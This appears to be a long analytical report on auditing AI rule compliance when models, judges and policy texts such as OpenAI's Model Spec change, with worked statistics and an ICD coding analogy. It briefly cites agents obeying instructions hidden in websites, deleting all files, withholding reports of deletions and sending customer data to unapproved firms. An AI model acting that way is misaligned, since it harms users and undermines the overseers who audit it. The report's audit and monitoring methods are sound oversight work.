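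Facchini treats an audit result as a claim about one date and recommends repeating the audit when the model changes, not only at fixed intervals. Signs that should trigger a new audit are a deprecation notice, a redirect to another model, or a change in the *fingerprint*, a code that identifies the system behind a reply.

Providers don't always give much warning before changing a model. Facchini reviewed six companies' documents and found stated notice periods from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months for the models in the study and gave three. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. From October 8, 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google disclosed this in a changelog, but an auditor who kept using the old name and read only the replies could have missed it.

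Some models may change without a notice or a new name. The elite premium of Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 within five weeks, although the name returned with each reply stayed the same. Facchini repeated the test only once and can't rule out ordinary variation between runs. Still, a company shouldn't rely on notices and names alone. It can rerun a fixed set of cases every week or month and start a new audit when the results change by more than they normally vary between runs. Sunkavalli did this with 12 essays and discovered that one judge had become unavailable partway through the study.

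The same advice applies to the judge, which is often a commercial model too. The four-cell comparison needs both judges, so the company should run it before the provider retires the old judge. The cases that both judges score can also serve as a bridge sample between the two series.

### What the record needs to contain

A model name identifies only part of a judge. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a combination of six things: the model's weights, the template that formats its input, the rubric, the settings for generating text, the program that reads the verdict from the reply, and the system that serves the model. Changing any of them creates a new judge. An audit record should store the rubric, which is the rule being applied, separately from the other five. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether a change in results came from the rule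 or from the rest of the judge.

A change in results can also come from the program that reads the judge's verdict, which is easy to overlook. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate which of two responses was better. When they paired a weak judge with a strong one, accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. But their program had recorded every unreadable first answer as a vote for response A and hadn't stored the raw replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from replacing those default votes.

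For a later reader to assign a change to the rule, the judge or the model, each record needs these fields:

| Part | Fields |
|---|---|
| Rule | The exact text the judge read, including lists and definitions, with its hash |
| Judge | The identifier requested, the model name and fingerprint returned, the prompt template, the generation settings and the time of the call |
| Reading of the verdict | The raw reply, any score and cut-off, whether the program could read the reply, and what it did if not |
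| Model under test | The identifier requested, the name and fingerprint returned, the system prompt, tools, settings and any separate safety filter, and the time of the call |
| Case | The exact request, the relevant context and the full response or action |

A company can store repeated fields in a separate file and put only that file's hash in each entry. For open models that it runs itself, it can also hash the weights. For commercial models, which can be updated without a name change, it should keep the dated results of its fixed test cases with the log. If those results jump in the second week of October while every name stays the same, a later reader knows to look for a hidden change in that week.

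A reader can't always tell from these fields alone what caused a change in results. If the company changed only the judge between two groups of records, and the agents' tasks were similar, a reader can reasonably attribute a jump in the flag rate to the judge. If it changed the rule, the judge and the agents' model on the same day, the fields show only which comparisons someone still has to run.

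## Whether compliance scores form a trend when the Model Spec changes

In March 2026, OpenAI published scores for six of its models, all graded by the same judge against one text of the Model Spec. Only the model varied, so differences in the scores mostly reflect the models rather than the judge or the rules. The scores run from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. But OpenAI had revised the Model Spec several times since it trained the older models, so it graded them partly against rules written later. It has revised the document twice more since March, so a new round of scores would rest on a different text.

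### Revisions from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released the first Model Spec in 2024 and the second version in February 2025. The second version reorganized the document around a *chain of command*, which ranks instructions by who gave them. As Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, noted, some rules had previously stood above and outside that ranking, and the chain of command now contained all the others. The table lists five of the later updates. OpenAI's release notes describe the first four, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the note for the fifth:

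| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | Principles for agents; a new style of refusal; the top authority level renamed from Platform to Root and placed above System |
| October 27, 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania; a new section against encouraging emotional reliance on the model; implicit authority for some tool outputs; copy edits |
| December 18, 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17; minor edits |
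| August 18, 2026 | A new section on capabilities and limits; clarifications on teens and false premises; outdated guidance removed; copy edits |
| October 29, 2026 | Reorganization around five values; new guidance on context, memory and oversight; some defaults changed; most style guidance removed; "GPT" in place of "the assistant" |

OpenAI keeps a public archive of every version of the Model Spec released from February 12, 2025 onward, so anyone can hash those versions or compare them line by line. The archive does not include the first version.

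Some edits that look like renaming also change a rule. Before September 2025, the Platform and System levels had the same authority. An auditor who treats "Platform" and "Root" as two names for one level would miss that system messages can no longer override the rules at that level.

The December update mainly changes how the model should treat teenagers. For example, it requires the model to refuse immersive violent roleplay with them. It makes only minor edits to the rules for adults, so a series of verdicts on adults' conversations could probably continue across the update, as long as each record shows whether the model was supposed to treat the user as a teenager.

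### The August 2026 update under the four accounts

OpenAI identifies versions of the Model Spec by date, and its release notes describe the edits without stating which of them make a new rule. Whether the August version is the same rule as its predecessor depends on the account of rule identity and on the edit:

| Edit | Same text? | Same declared rule? | Same meaning? | Same decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
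| Copy edits | No | Yes, if the label is accurate | Yes, if the label is accurate | Yes, unless the grader reacts to wording |
| Clarified handling of false premises | No | Depends on whether a clarification counts as new content | Only if the old text already required the same handling | Needs a test on questions with false premises |
| Outdated guidance removed | No | No, if content must stay fixed | No | Perhaps for new models but not for old ones |
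| New section on capabilities and limits | No | No, if content must stay fixed | Only if it restates existing duties | Needs a test on requests that the model can't fulfill |

The new section may add less than its heading suggests. OpenAI (2025) already told the assistant, in the October 2025 version, to be explicit when it can't fulfill an instruction. If the new section only gathers duties like this in one place, a reader could reasonably judge that the Spec's meaning hasn't changed. A content-fixed keeper would have to agree, even though the release note lists the section as new.

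Removing guidance can affect old and new models' compliance scores differently. The August note doesn't identify the guidance that OpenAI removed, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives an example of such guidance. The Model Spec advised earlier models to show their work before answering hard calculations, and newer models learn to do this without the advice. Suppose GPT-4o answers a hard calculation with only a number. A grader might fail that answer under the old text and pass it after the advice is removed. A newer model that shows its work would pass under both versions, so a behavioral diff that used only the newer model's answers would find no change.

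A single verdict on the whole August update would hide these differences, so it makes more sense to compare the versions clause by clause. OpenAI's evaluation would allow this because each test prompt belongs to one clause. If a clause and the definitions and examples it depends on stayed the same, its scores could form a continuous trend through August. The overall score could do so only if someone showed that the edited clauses didn't affect it.

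### Passages from before and after a revision

The October 2025 Model Spec required the assistant to follow all applicable instructions except those that clashed with an instruction from a higher authority or with "a later instruction at the same authority". When Guo and Wolfe quoted this clause in March 2026, the second exception was missing. OpenAI may have removed it in the December edits, or Guo and Wolfe may have shortened the clause.

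The shorter clause is stricter when read alone. Suppose a user asks for every answer in French and later asks for English. A literal grader could fail an English answer because it breaks the first request. But under a separate passage in the October 2025 text, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. If that passage is still there, a grader with the whole document should pass the English answer under either wording. The missing words would matter more if an auditor gave the grader one clause at a time.

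The October 2026 update changed one rule's authority as well as its wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the rule on controlling and communicating side effects had moved from root level to user level. No one can override a root-level rule, but a user can explicitly override a user-level one. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete old build files and not to report what it removed, and the agent complies. A grader could fail the agent under the old text and pass it under the new one. Mowshowitz cites a Claude model's opinion that the move changes nothing in practice, given what users could already do. Running cases like this one under both texts would test that.

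The list of risks changed too. The October 2025 version had three categories: misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new ones are third-party manipulation, failures originating with GPT, and harmful user or developer instructions. The examples below come from the old text, and the last column shows where they would most naturally go now:

| Example | Old category | Likely new category |
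|---|---|---|
| Asked to clean up a desktop, the assistant deletes all the files | Misaligned goals | Failures originating with GPT |
| The assistant follows malicious instructions hidden in a website | Misaligned goals | Third-party manipulation |
| The assistant gives an incorrect medication dosage | Execution errors | Failures originating with GPT |
| The assistant gives self-harm instructions on request | Harmful instructions | Harmful user or developer instructions |

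Suppose an auditor uses these categories to sort incidents, and a year's log has 40 cases of misaligned goals and 20 execution errors. If 15 of the 40 involved hidden instructions from outsiders, the same 60 incidents become 15 cases of third-party manipulation and 45 failures originating with GPT under the revised categories. The auditor can still compare the total with later years, but can convert the old category counts only if the records describe each incident well enough to identify those 15.

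Mowshowitz judges the new Model Spec "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one, with its main prohibitions, the "red lines", unchanged. This is good evidence that OpenAI kept its basic approach. It is weaker evidence that compliance scores are comparable, because a score adds up verdicts on many smaller rules. The red lines are also partly commitments about how OpenAI will let people use its models, and OpenAI acknowledges that its public commitments go beyond what anyone can measure directly in a model's behavior. A compliance score therefore probably covers other parts of the Model Spec better than it covers the red lines, which are the most stable part.

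Mowshowitz also disputes OpenAI's label "style guidance" for the passages the update retires. They include the user-level sections on loving humanity and being curious, which Mowshowitz doesn't regard as matters of style. If those sections affected how a model treats people, removing them changed more than its tone. An auditor shouldn't rely on the label to decide that old and new scores are comparable.

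### What the March 2026 scores measure

Model Spec Evals has 596 prompts for 225 focus areas, each an important clause of the Model Spec, so each clause has fewer than three prompts on average. The prompts are short text conversations, mostly everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe expect to add images, tool use, longer conversations and adversarial cases later.

The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, guided by the Model Spec and a short rubric for each prompt. A response needed a median score of 6 or 7 out of 7 to pass. The six models include three that reason before answering and three that don't:

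| Type of model | Before GPT-5 | GPT-5 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without extended reasoning | GPT-4o: 72% | GPT-5 Instant: 82% | GPT-5.3 Instant: 84% |
| With extended reasoning | o3: 80% | GPT-5 Thinking: 89% | GPT-5.4 Thinking: 87% |

Scores in both rows rise clearly up to GPT-5 and barely change afterwards. If the 596 prompts were a random sample, the difference between two models would have a standard error of roughly two points. The gains of 10 and 9 points up to GPT-5 are much larger than that. The later changes, a gain of two points in one row and a loss of two in the other, could easily be due to chance.

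GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own responses, and it got the highest score. Models such as GPT-5 also helped write the prompts and rubrics. Researchers reviewed every prompt and rubric and checked the rubrics against human labels on sample responses. These checks make a large error less likely, but they don't rule out a small preference for the grader's own way of answering. A two-point preference would be enough to explain why GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking. Regrading the same responses with another model would help test this.

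Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur. A score of 87% doesn't mean that the model breaks the rules in 13% of real conversations. It also doesn't measure how the model would do on harder cases, such as the value conflicts in the stress test by Zhang and colleagues.

### What a later text does to an older model's score

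Guo and Wolfe expected some increase in compliance scores across model generations because the Model Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. In its companion article, OpenAI calls the effect of grading those models against newer policies "small", but neither source gives a figure.

Grading every model against the March 2026 evaluation text is the right way to measure whether newer models behave more as that text requires. Measuring whether OpenAI has become better at getting models to follow the rules it had when it trained them requires scoring each model against the version in force when it was trained.

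Write *S*(model, text) for a model's score under a text. For GPT-4o and GPT-5.3 Instant, the published gap is:

*S*(GPT-5.3, late) − *S*(GPT-4o, late) = 84 − 72 = 12

Here "late" is the text used in March 2026. Guo and Wolfe don't date it, but it was probably the December 2025 version, the last one in the release notes before then. Let "early" be the text from when OpenAI trained GPT-4o. Adding and subtracting *S*(GPT-4o, early) splits the gap into two parts:

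[*S*(GPT-5.3, late) − *S*(GPT-4o, early)] + [*S*(GPT-4o, early) − *S*(GPT-4o, late)]

The first part is the improvement in following the rules of the time, assuming that the late text is a fair standard for GPT-5.3 Instant. The second is the number of points GPT-4o loses by being graded under the later rules instead of the early ones. If GPT-4o would have scored 75% under the early text, nine of the 12 points would come from improvement and three from the revisions.

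GPT-5 Thinking's result is some evidence that rules written after a model's training don't always lower its score much. OpenAI released GPT-5 before the updates of September, October and December 2025, yet GPT-5 Thinking got the highest score. It failed only 11% of the test, so the later rules can't have lowered its score by more than 11 points. For GPT-4o, the same reasoning gives a much looser limit of 28 points.

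Revisions can also raise scores. OpenAI usually aims to write the Model Spec between zero and three months ahead of its models' present behavior. When training produces behavior that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats the conflict as a serious bug and fixes it by adjusting either the behavior or the document. Suppose the Model Spec requires a model to ask before deleting any file, but the current model asks only before permanent deletions. If OpenAI decides that this behavior is sensible and amends the text to match, the model's score rises though its behavior hasn't changed. An older model that never asks still fails, so the gap between the two models' scores widens.

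### Measuring the effect of the revisions

OpenAI could measure the second part of the gap with the responses that it has already graded, if it kept them:

1. For each prompt, find the corresponding clause in the text from the older model's training period, and mark it as unchanged, changed or absent.
2. Have the same grader score the older model's responses under both texts, several times each.
3. Report the results separately for unchanged and changed clauses. Where the clause was absent, report how often the old model failed the new requirement.

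This is the four-cell design with only the rule changing. The rubrics complicate it because they explain compliance under the late text, so a grader given the early Model Spec with a late rubric might still apply the late rule. OpenAI would have to write a matching rubric for each text or run both comparisons without rubrics. Guo and Wolfe think the Model Spec is sufficient in theory, but they found that rubrics make grading more accurate, so leaving them out would probably add errors.

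The first step alone would limit how large the effect could be. If only 30 of the 596 prompts test clauses that OpenAI added or changed after training GPT-4o, the revisions can't have lowered its score by more than about five points. The revisions could explain the whole 12-point gap only if GPT-4o failed at least 72 more prompts, about one in eight, under the late text than under the early one.

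People outside OpenAI could attempt a version of this from February 2025 onward using the archived texts, but they would have to infer from dates which text guided each model's training. They also couldn't always tell from a model's name which version OpenAI tested. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant in October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, and the published table doesn't show whether the model's 82% score is from before or after that update.

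### When the prompts change with the document

Guo and Wolfe intend the prompts to change as the Model Spec does. This is sensible, because a test of current rules shouldn't include questions about deleted ones. But the next overall score could then rise or fall because the mix of questions changed.

Suppose 60 of the 596 prompts concern style, and a model passes 70% of those and 90% of the rest. Its overall score is:

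(60 × 0.70 + 536 × 0.90) / 596 ≈ 88%

If OpenAI drops the style prompts after the October 2026 update, the same responses score 90%, two points higher, even though the model hasn't changed. In the March results, the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking was almost 30 points on the section about doing the best work, compared with 17 points overall. Changing that section's share of the prompts would therefore noticeably change the apparent progress between generations.

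The reorganization also makes scores for individual sections hard to compare over time. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new section on faithfulness to human intent includes an updated chain of command and a new subsection on context. A score for that section would cover more than the old chain-of-command score, so plotting the two as one line would be misleading.

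Counts of rules don't show how much the Model Spec grew. Xie and colleagues found 405 rules in the August 2026 text, while Guo and Wolfe used 225 focus areas in March. But the two teams divided the document in different ways and for different purposes, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI added 180 rules.

OpenAI's earlier results also can't form a trend with the 87% score from 2026. OpenAI had already begun testing models on a set of difficult prompts for each principle when it released the February 2025 version, but the March 2026 suite covers the document more fully and has a different mix of prompts.

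The simplest remedy is to retest several older models with each new edition of the prompts, as OpenAI did in March. This gives a fair comparison within each edition. To connect one edition to the next, OpenAI would also need a bridge sample. It could keep the prompts whose clauses haven't changed and grade the March responses to them under both the old and the new Model Spec. If the scores hardly differ, the series can continue for those prompts.

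### Tracing a clause in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's revision of Claude's constitution changed the document's form as well as its content. The 2023 constitution was a list of short principles for choosing the better of two responses. One was to choose the response that most supports freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood. The January 2026 constitution is a long essay that describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and gives reasons. Anthropic's stated reason for the change was that a model needs to understand why it should behave in a certain way to use good judgment in new situations.

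Both versions have a date and a published explanation, but this is not enough to match individual verdicts under one version to verdicts under the other. An auditor can record which of the 2023 principles a response violated, but a sentence about honesty in the 2026 essay may depend on several paragraphs about care, autonomy and the limits of Claude's knowledge. If one old principle influenced five passages, deciding which of them is its successor requires interpreting the whole essay.

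The hard constraints are easier to trace. An auditor can compare a ban on help with bioweapons to any earlier rule on the same subject and run the same requests under both. For the rest of the guidance, comparing verdicts is more promising than matching sentences. An auditor could choose 300 requests that test honesty and have one judge assess the same responses to them under the old principles and the new essay. The test would show whether the two standards lead to the same verdicts on those responses, but not which passage caused any difference.

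The Model Spec is still easier to audit in this respect. Mowshowitz describes it as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as emphasizing character and virtue. He thinks the October update widened this difference. But OpenAI also wants its models to use judgment where their instructions give no explicit answer. An auditor learns less from finding one clause unchanged when the verdict depends more on weighing five values.

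Developers have few outside standards for handling such changes, and Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists on writing these documents. It would help if developers gave every clause a permanent identifier and published, with each revision, a table of which clauses were kept, changed, split, merged or removed. Auditors would still need to check the developer's labels, but they would know which passages to compare.

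### Claims of progress that the scores support

The March results support the claim that, on simple text requests and with GPT-5 Thinking as the judge, GPT-5 and later models followed the text used in the evaluation more consistently than GPT-4o and o3 did. The gains are too large to be plausibly due to chance. A change in the text can't explain them either, because all six models were judged against the same text.

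OpenAI also likely became better at getting models to follow the rules in force at the time. The effect of the revisions would have to be large to cancel the gains up to GPT-5, and OpenAI believes it is small. But that estimate remains OpenAI's judgment until it publishes scores for older models under older versions of the Model Spec, or at least the number of prompts that test changed clauses.

The results don't show further progress after GPT-5. Correcting for later rules probably wouldn't reveal any, because if those rules lowered GPT-5's score, it would have scored even higher under the version of the Model Spec that applied to it. The small changes since GPT-5 may instead reflect the choice of prompts, the grader's preferences or a test too coarse to detect improvement.

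The March scores also cannot show whether OpenAI's models follow the October 2026 Model Spec better than earlier models followed earlier versions. If a newer model scores 92% on a revised set of prompts, the five-point rise from GPT-5.4 Thinking's 87% would combine the effects of changes in the model, the rules and the prompts. OpenAI would also need to run GPT-5.4 Thinking on the revised set to find out how much of the rise comes from the new model.

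## What goes wrong in long audits, and whether old records can be rejudged

OpenAI can give an old model new prompts and score it again, but a company that audits working agents can't repeat the actions those agents took in January. It can answer later questions about January only from its records.

Suppose the company uses all four versions of the customer-data rule in one year, for three months each. Its software derives a rule's identifier from a hash of the text alone. The same judge works all year, and for every ten sends it flags under "must not", it flags seven under "should avoid". The agents behave the same way throughout, except in August and September, when a new model makes them send customer data to unapproved firms more often. Leaving chance variation aside, the monthly flags are:

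| Months | Version in force | Flags per month in the log | Flags per month if version 1 had applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| April to June | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| July | 3 | 42 | 60 |
| August and September | 3 | 56 | 80 |
| October to December | 4 | 48 | 60 |

### Four faults in one year of records

The agents made the same 60 sends in July as in June, but the judge let 18 of them through because of the weaker verb. A manager who looks only at the log therefore sees a 30% fall that isn't a real improvement.

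The looser rule then hides a real worsening. The log shows 154 flags for July to September, 14% fewer than the 180 of the previous quarter. Version 1 would have produced 220, a rise of 22%. The rise from 42 flags in July to 56 in August is some evidence of the worsening, since version 3 applied in both months. But with 1,000 actions a month, that difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so even a careful auditor could attribute it to chance.

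A new identifier can also hide repeat violations. Suppose the company pauses any agent that breaks the same rule in two consecutive months. In March, 50 agents cause the 60 flags, and 20 of them cause flags again in April. Version 2 rewords the rule without changing any obligation, but it has a new hash and therefore a new identifier, so the software finds no earlier violations. It treats all 20 agents as first-time offenders and pauses none. April's total of 60 is still correct, so checking the totals would not reveal the mistake.

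In October the text returns to its original wording and the hash to its original value, because the approved list is outside the hashed file. The software therefore pools January to March with October to December and reports 324 flags in 6,000 actions, or 5.4%, although the rate was 6% under version 1 and 4.8% under version 4. If the company uses 5.4% as its baseline for the next year, a month with 54 flags will look normal, even though that is an eighth more than version 4 produced for the same behavior.

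### Judging old cases again under the new rule

The most direct repair is to take the stored cases and judge all of them under version 4. If a fifth of the sends that version 1 forbids went to the three new firms all year, the quarterly totals become:

| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags in the log | 180 | 180 | 154 | 144 |
| Flags after rejudging under version 4 | 144 | 144 | 176 | 144 |

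The third quarter now looks like the worst of the year, although its logged total was lower than either earlier quarter's.

Which cases the company has to rejudge depends on whether the new version forbids anything the old one permitted. Version 4 permits everything that version 1 permitted, so a perfect judge would need to rejudge only the 180 flags from the first quarter. For the third quarter it would also have to rejudge the passes, because version 3 permitted some sends that version 4 forbids. With a noisy judge, rejudging only the flags is a mistake in either case. It can remove wrong flags but can't add the ones the judge missed, so the count would fall even if the rule hadn't changed. The company should also rejudge at least a random sample of the passes.

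Rejudging also shows only how version 4 would classify what the agents did in January, not what they would have done under version 4. An agent that had read the policy may have held back a report for the analytics firm because the firm wasn't on the list, so the records would contain no send to rejudge.

### When the record can't decide the new rule

The company can rejudge a case only if the record contains the information needed to apply the new rule. Nian and colleagues formalize this for *structural policies*, rules that a program can check from the fields of a record. Such a check returns comply, violate, or undecidable.

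A rule is undecidable from an audit record if it requires a field that is missing from every logged step that could supply it. A decision requires all the rule's fields, and combining the steps doesn't recover the missing one. Logging more events of the same kind doesn't help, because each new entry lacks the same field.

Suppose that in March the company logged whether each send contained customer data, whether it left the company, and whether the recipient was on the approved list that day, but not the recipient's name. That was enough to apply version 1. Version 4 also requires the name, because a recipient logged as "not on the list in March" could be the analytics firm, which has since been approved, or a firm that is still unapproved.

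By the definition that Nian and colleagues use, version 4 is undecidable from this record, but most individual cases can still be decided. Version 4 passes any send that contains no customer data or went to a firm already on the list, so the month's 940 passes stand and only the 60 flags are undecidable. The number of flags under version 4 could be anything from 0 to 60, a range that is accurate but useless for tracking a trend. A language model that has to choose between "pass" and "flag" may guess in these cases, so its instructions should allow it to answer "undecidable".

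A log can look complete but lack necessary details. Nian and colleagues separately measure how many relevant actions a log records and how many of the necessary fields each entry keeps. A log that includes every database query an agent made but omits the arguments and returned data would score perfectly on the first measure and near zero on the second.

Missing entries are also ambiguous. Suppose next year's rules require a person to approve the first transfer to any firm, and the old log contains no approvals. Either nobody approved these transfers or the system didn't record approvals. Nian and colleagues suggest that telling these cases apart may require explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. A judge that treats a missing entry as a missing approval would flag every first transfer in the archive.

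Later analysis can't fill these gaps. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text agents write, so that an auditor without logs can work out which agent wrote each passage. It attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly, but they say it cannot check policies, so it wouldn't recover a recipient's name that nobody stored.

Before the company promises a rejudged series, it can check whether its old log has the fields the new policy needs. If the new policy has 20 rules and three of them need fields that the log lacks, the company can rejudge old cases under the other 17 but has to treat those three differently.

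### Changing the rule of a running monitor

Some systems run a *monitor*, a program that checks events as they happen and stores only what it needs for later verdicts instead of a full log. Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026), in *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*, ask when such a monitor can switch to a new rule using only its stored state. After the switch, it must return the verdicts it would have returned if it had applied the new rule from the beginning.

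They write [*s*] for the set of histories that leave a monitor in a state equivalent to the one it reaches after history *s*. Two states are equivalent if no future events could make the monitor treat them differently. Switching from rule 1 to rule 2 is possible exactly when

[*s*]₁ ⊆ [*s*]₂ for every history *s*

In words, if the old monitor could not distinguish two histories, the new rule must not need to distinguish them either.

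In one of their examples, a public registry has to notify users within 30 days of an administrative action, and the law shortens the deadline to 15 days. The old monitor already stores how long each notice has been outstanding, so it can apply the shorter deadline at once. The same condition shows that the opposite change can fail. Under a 15-day deadline, notices outstanding for 20 and 40 days are both overdue, and a monitor that stores only what that rule requires would record them identically. It could not then apply a 30-day rule, under which only the second notice is overdue.

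Hublet and colleagues also give a pair of rules for which the switch is impossible. The old rule requires a notification within 30 days of processing someone's data. The new one requires that each notification be followed by another within 30 days. Suppose one history contains only a notification on day 0, and another contains no events. Neither includes any data processing, so the old monitor is in the same state on day 30 in both. If no notification has arrived by day 31, the first history breaks the new rule and the second doesn't, but the old monitor's state doesn't show which history occurred.

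The customer-data rule can fail in the same way. Suppose a monitor for version 1 stores only the number of violations by each agent:

| What the agent did in March | State under version 1 | Correct state under version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent customer data to the analytics firm | 1 violation | 0 violations |
| Sent customer data to a firm on neither list | 1 violation | 1 violation |

Both rows have the same old state but need different states under version 4, so no conversion can be right for both. The switch would have worked if the monitor had stored the recipients' names along with the count.

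Two rules with the same meaning can differ in whether their monitors can continue after a revision, because most monitors keep a separate piece of state for each part of a rule. For example, one version might flag an agent if it "has ever sent customer data to an unapproved firm, or has ever posted it publicly", and another if it "has ever sent customer data to an unapproved firm or posted it publicly". A monitor for the first version stores two facts, while a monitor for the second may store only that at least one of the two happened. If the company later drops the clause on public posting, only the first monitor can continue. A company that expects revisions should therefore store the parts of a verdict separately, even where the current rule doesn't need them.

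Hublet and colleagues prove that a computer can determine whether the condition holds for rules written in certain temporal logics, though in the worst case the computation grows extremely fast with the length of the rule. The result doesn't cover rules written in prose, such as "should avoid", but the question of which distinctions the old record preserved applies to any rule.

### Coding the same deaths twice

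If rejudging everything is too expensive or no longer possible, the company can judge one set of cases under both versions of the rules and use the result to convert the old totals. US health statisticians do this when the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) changes. The ICD lists causes of death and contains rules for choosing the underlying cause from a death certificate. According to CDC's *Comparability ratio*, a new revision comes out every 10 to 20 years and breaks the continuity of the statistics.

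The United States moved from the ninth revision to the tenth in 1999. To measure the effect, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, compared the underlying causes that each revision gave for 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, about 80% of that year's total. For each cause they calculated a *comparability ratio*:

*C* = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

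For influenza and pneumonia the ratio was 0.6982. Multiplying the 1998 deaths by it changes the trend completely:

| | 1998 | 1999 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths as first counted | 91,871 | 63,686 | −30.7% |
| 1998 deaths converted to ICD-10 | 64,144 | 63,686 | −0.7% |

Almost the whole fall came from one coding rule. ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than ICD-9 did. If a certificate lists both a stroke and pneumonia, for example, the death now usually counts as a stroke death. The company's July figures showed the same kind of false improvement.

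A revision can reclassify individual cases and still produce a ratio near 1. The ratio for cancer was 1.0068, even though a substantial number of deaths moved into the category from pneumonia and others moved out, many of them to HIV. The cancer total could continue across the revision, but it no longer covered quite the same deaths.

Ratios also go out of date. Anderson and colleagues found a ratio of 1.55 for Alzheimer's disease using deaths from 1996. Doctors then increasingly reported "Alzheimer's-type dementia", which ICD-9 counted as something else and ICD-10 counts as Alzheimer's. Anderson's team estimated that the ratio would have been at least 1.69 using 1998 deaths and could reach 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999. The company's ratio would drift in the same way if its agents started sending more data to the three new firms.

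The choice of cases to rejudge also matters. The coding software rejected about 20% of the 1996 records, more than 450,000, and people had recoded only 13,703 in time. Anderson and colleagues thought this unlikely to bias most ratios seriously. *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes* is more cautious about similar omissions in Italy and Canada, because the missing records were probably the hardest to code. A safety team could easily make this mistake by leaving out the cases its judge couldn't decide, which are the ones where a new wording is most likely to change the verdict.

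Borrowing a ratio is risky. *Cause-specific mortality time series analysis* warns that one country's ratio is unlikely to fit another, because reporting habits and interpretations of the coding rules differ. The same risk applies to two companies that share a guardrail policy but use different agents and judges.

If nobody coded any cases twice, a statistician can still estimate a ratio from the jump in the series. *Impact of unlinked deaths and coding changes on mortality trends* did this for a 1995 Swiss coding change, with a model that allowed for the trend around that date. This method is rougher than double coding. *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes* compared such estimates with the ratios from double coding in Canada and Italy, and found that the two methods agreed on the direction of the effects but not on their size. The method would fail for the company if the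 agents' model changed in the same month as the rule, since both changes would contribute to a single jump.

### A conversion ratio of 0.75 and its uncertainty

A set of cases judged under both rules is a *bridge sample*. Suppose the company draws 1,000 of its past actions at random and has its judge apply versions 1 and 4 to each. Version 1 flags 60 of them. Version 4 flags 45, all of which are among the 60. The conversion ratio is:

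*r* = 45/60 = 0.75

When the new version only removes flags, the standard error is:

√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*) = √(0.75 × 0.25/60) ≈ 0.056

Here *n* is the number of flags under the old version. The 95% range is 0.75 ± 0.11, or 0.64 to 0.86, which contains the example year's true ratio of 48/60, or 0.80. The formula also reproduces an official standard error. The Arizona Department of Health Services' *Cause-of-Death Categories and Comparability Ratios for Selected 113 Causes of Death* lists 30 salmonella deaths under ICD-10 and 37 under ICD-9, with a ratio of 0.8108 and a standard error of 0.0644.

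The ratio is less certain when a revision adds some flags as well as removing others. If five of the 45 flags were on actions that version 1 had passed, version 4 would have removed 20 flags and added five. The ratio would still be 0.75, but its standard error would rise to about 0.072.

The company can now convert the first quarter's 180 flags to version 4:

180 × 0.75 = 135

The fourth quarter had 144 flags. When comparing the two counts, the company has to allow for the error in the ratio and for chance variation in both counts, as Anderson and colleagues do in their formulas. The difference of 9 has a standard error of about 19, so it is no evidence of a change. Without the conversion, the fall from 180 to 144 would be two standard errors, which would pass an ordinary significance test, and the company could report it as progress.

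Leaving out chance variation makes a converted count look more precise than it is. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* gives a 95% range of 375.3 to 382.7 for a converted total of 379 septicemia deaths. That range reflects only the error in the ratio, but a count of that size would vary by roughly 19 from year to year by chance alone.

A bridge sample would also have revealed the hidden worsening. If the company had judged June's actions under both versions before the switch, it would have found 60 flags under version 2 and 42 under version 3, a ratio of 0.70. At that ratio, the second quarter's 180 flags convert to 126 under version 3. The third quarter had 154, a 22% rise that did not show in the log. The rise is only about 1.5 standard errors, which is a reason to investigate but not proof. To estimate a ratio near 0.75 to within ± 0.05,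 the company would need about 290 old flags, or 4,800 ordinary actions.

### Why a ratio can't correct single verdicts

A ratio of 0.75 means that three quarters of the old flags would remain under version 4, but it doesn't show which ones. Each send is either a pass or a violation under version 4. For example, the March send to the analytics firm passes, but a send to a firm on neither list is a violation.

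Suppose the company updated its records by deleting 15 of the 60 flags at random. The total would be correct, but on average only about four of the deleted flags would be ones that version 4 removes. The company would have wrongly deleted about 11 flags and wrongly kept about 11 others, so 22 or 23 of the 60 verdicts would be wrong. For the same reason, the company can't use a ratio to identify the 20 agents that the software should have paused in April.

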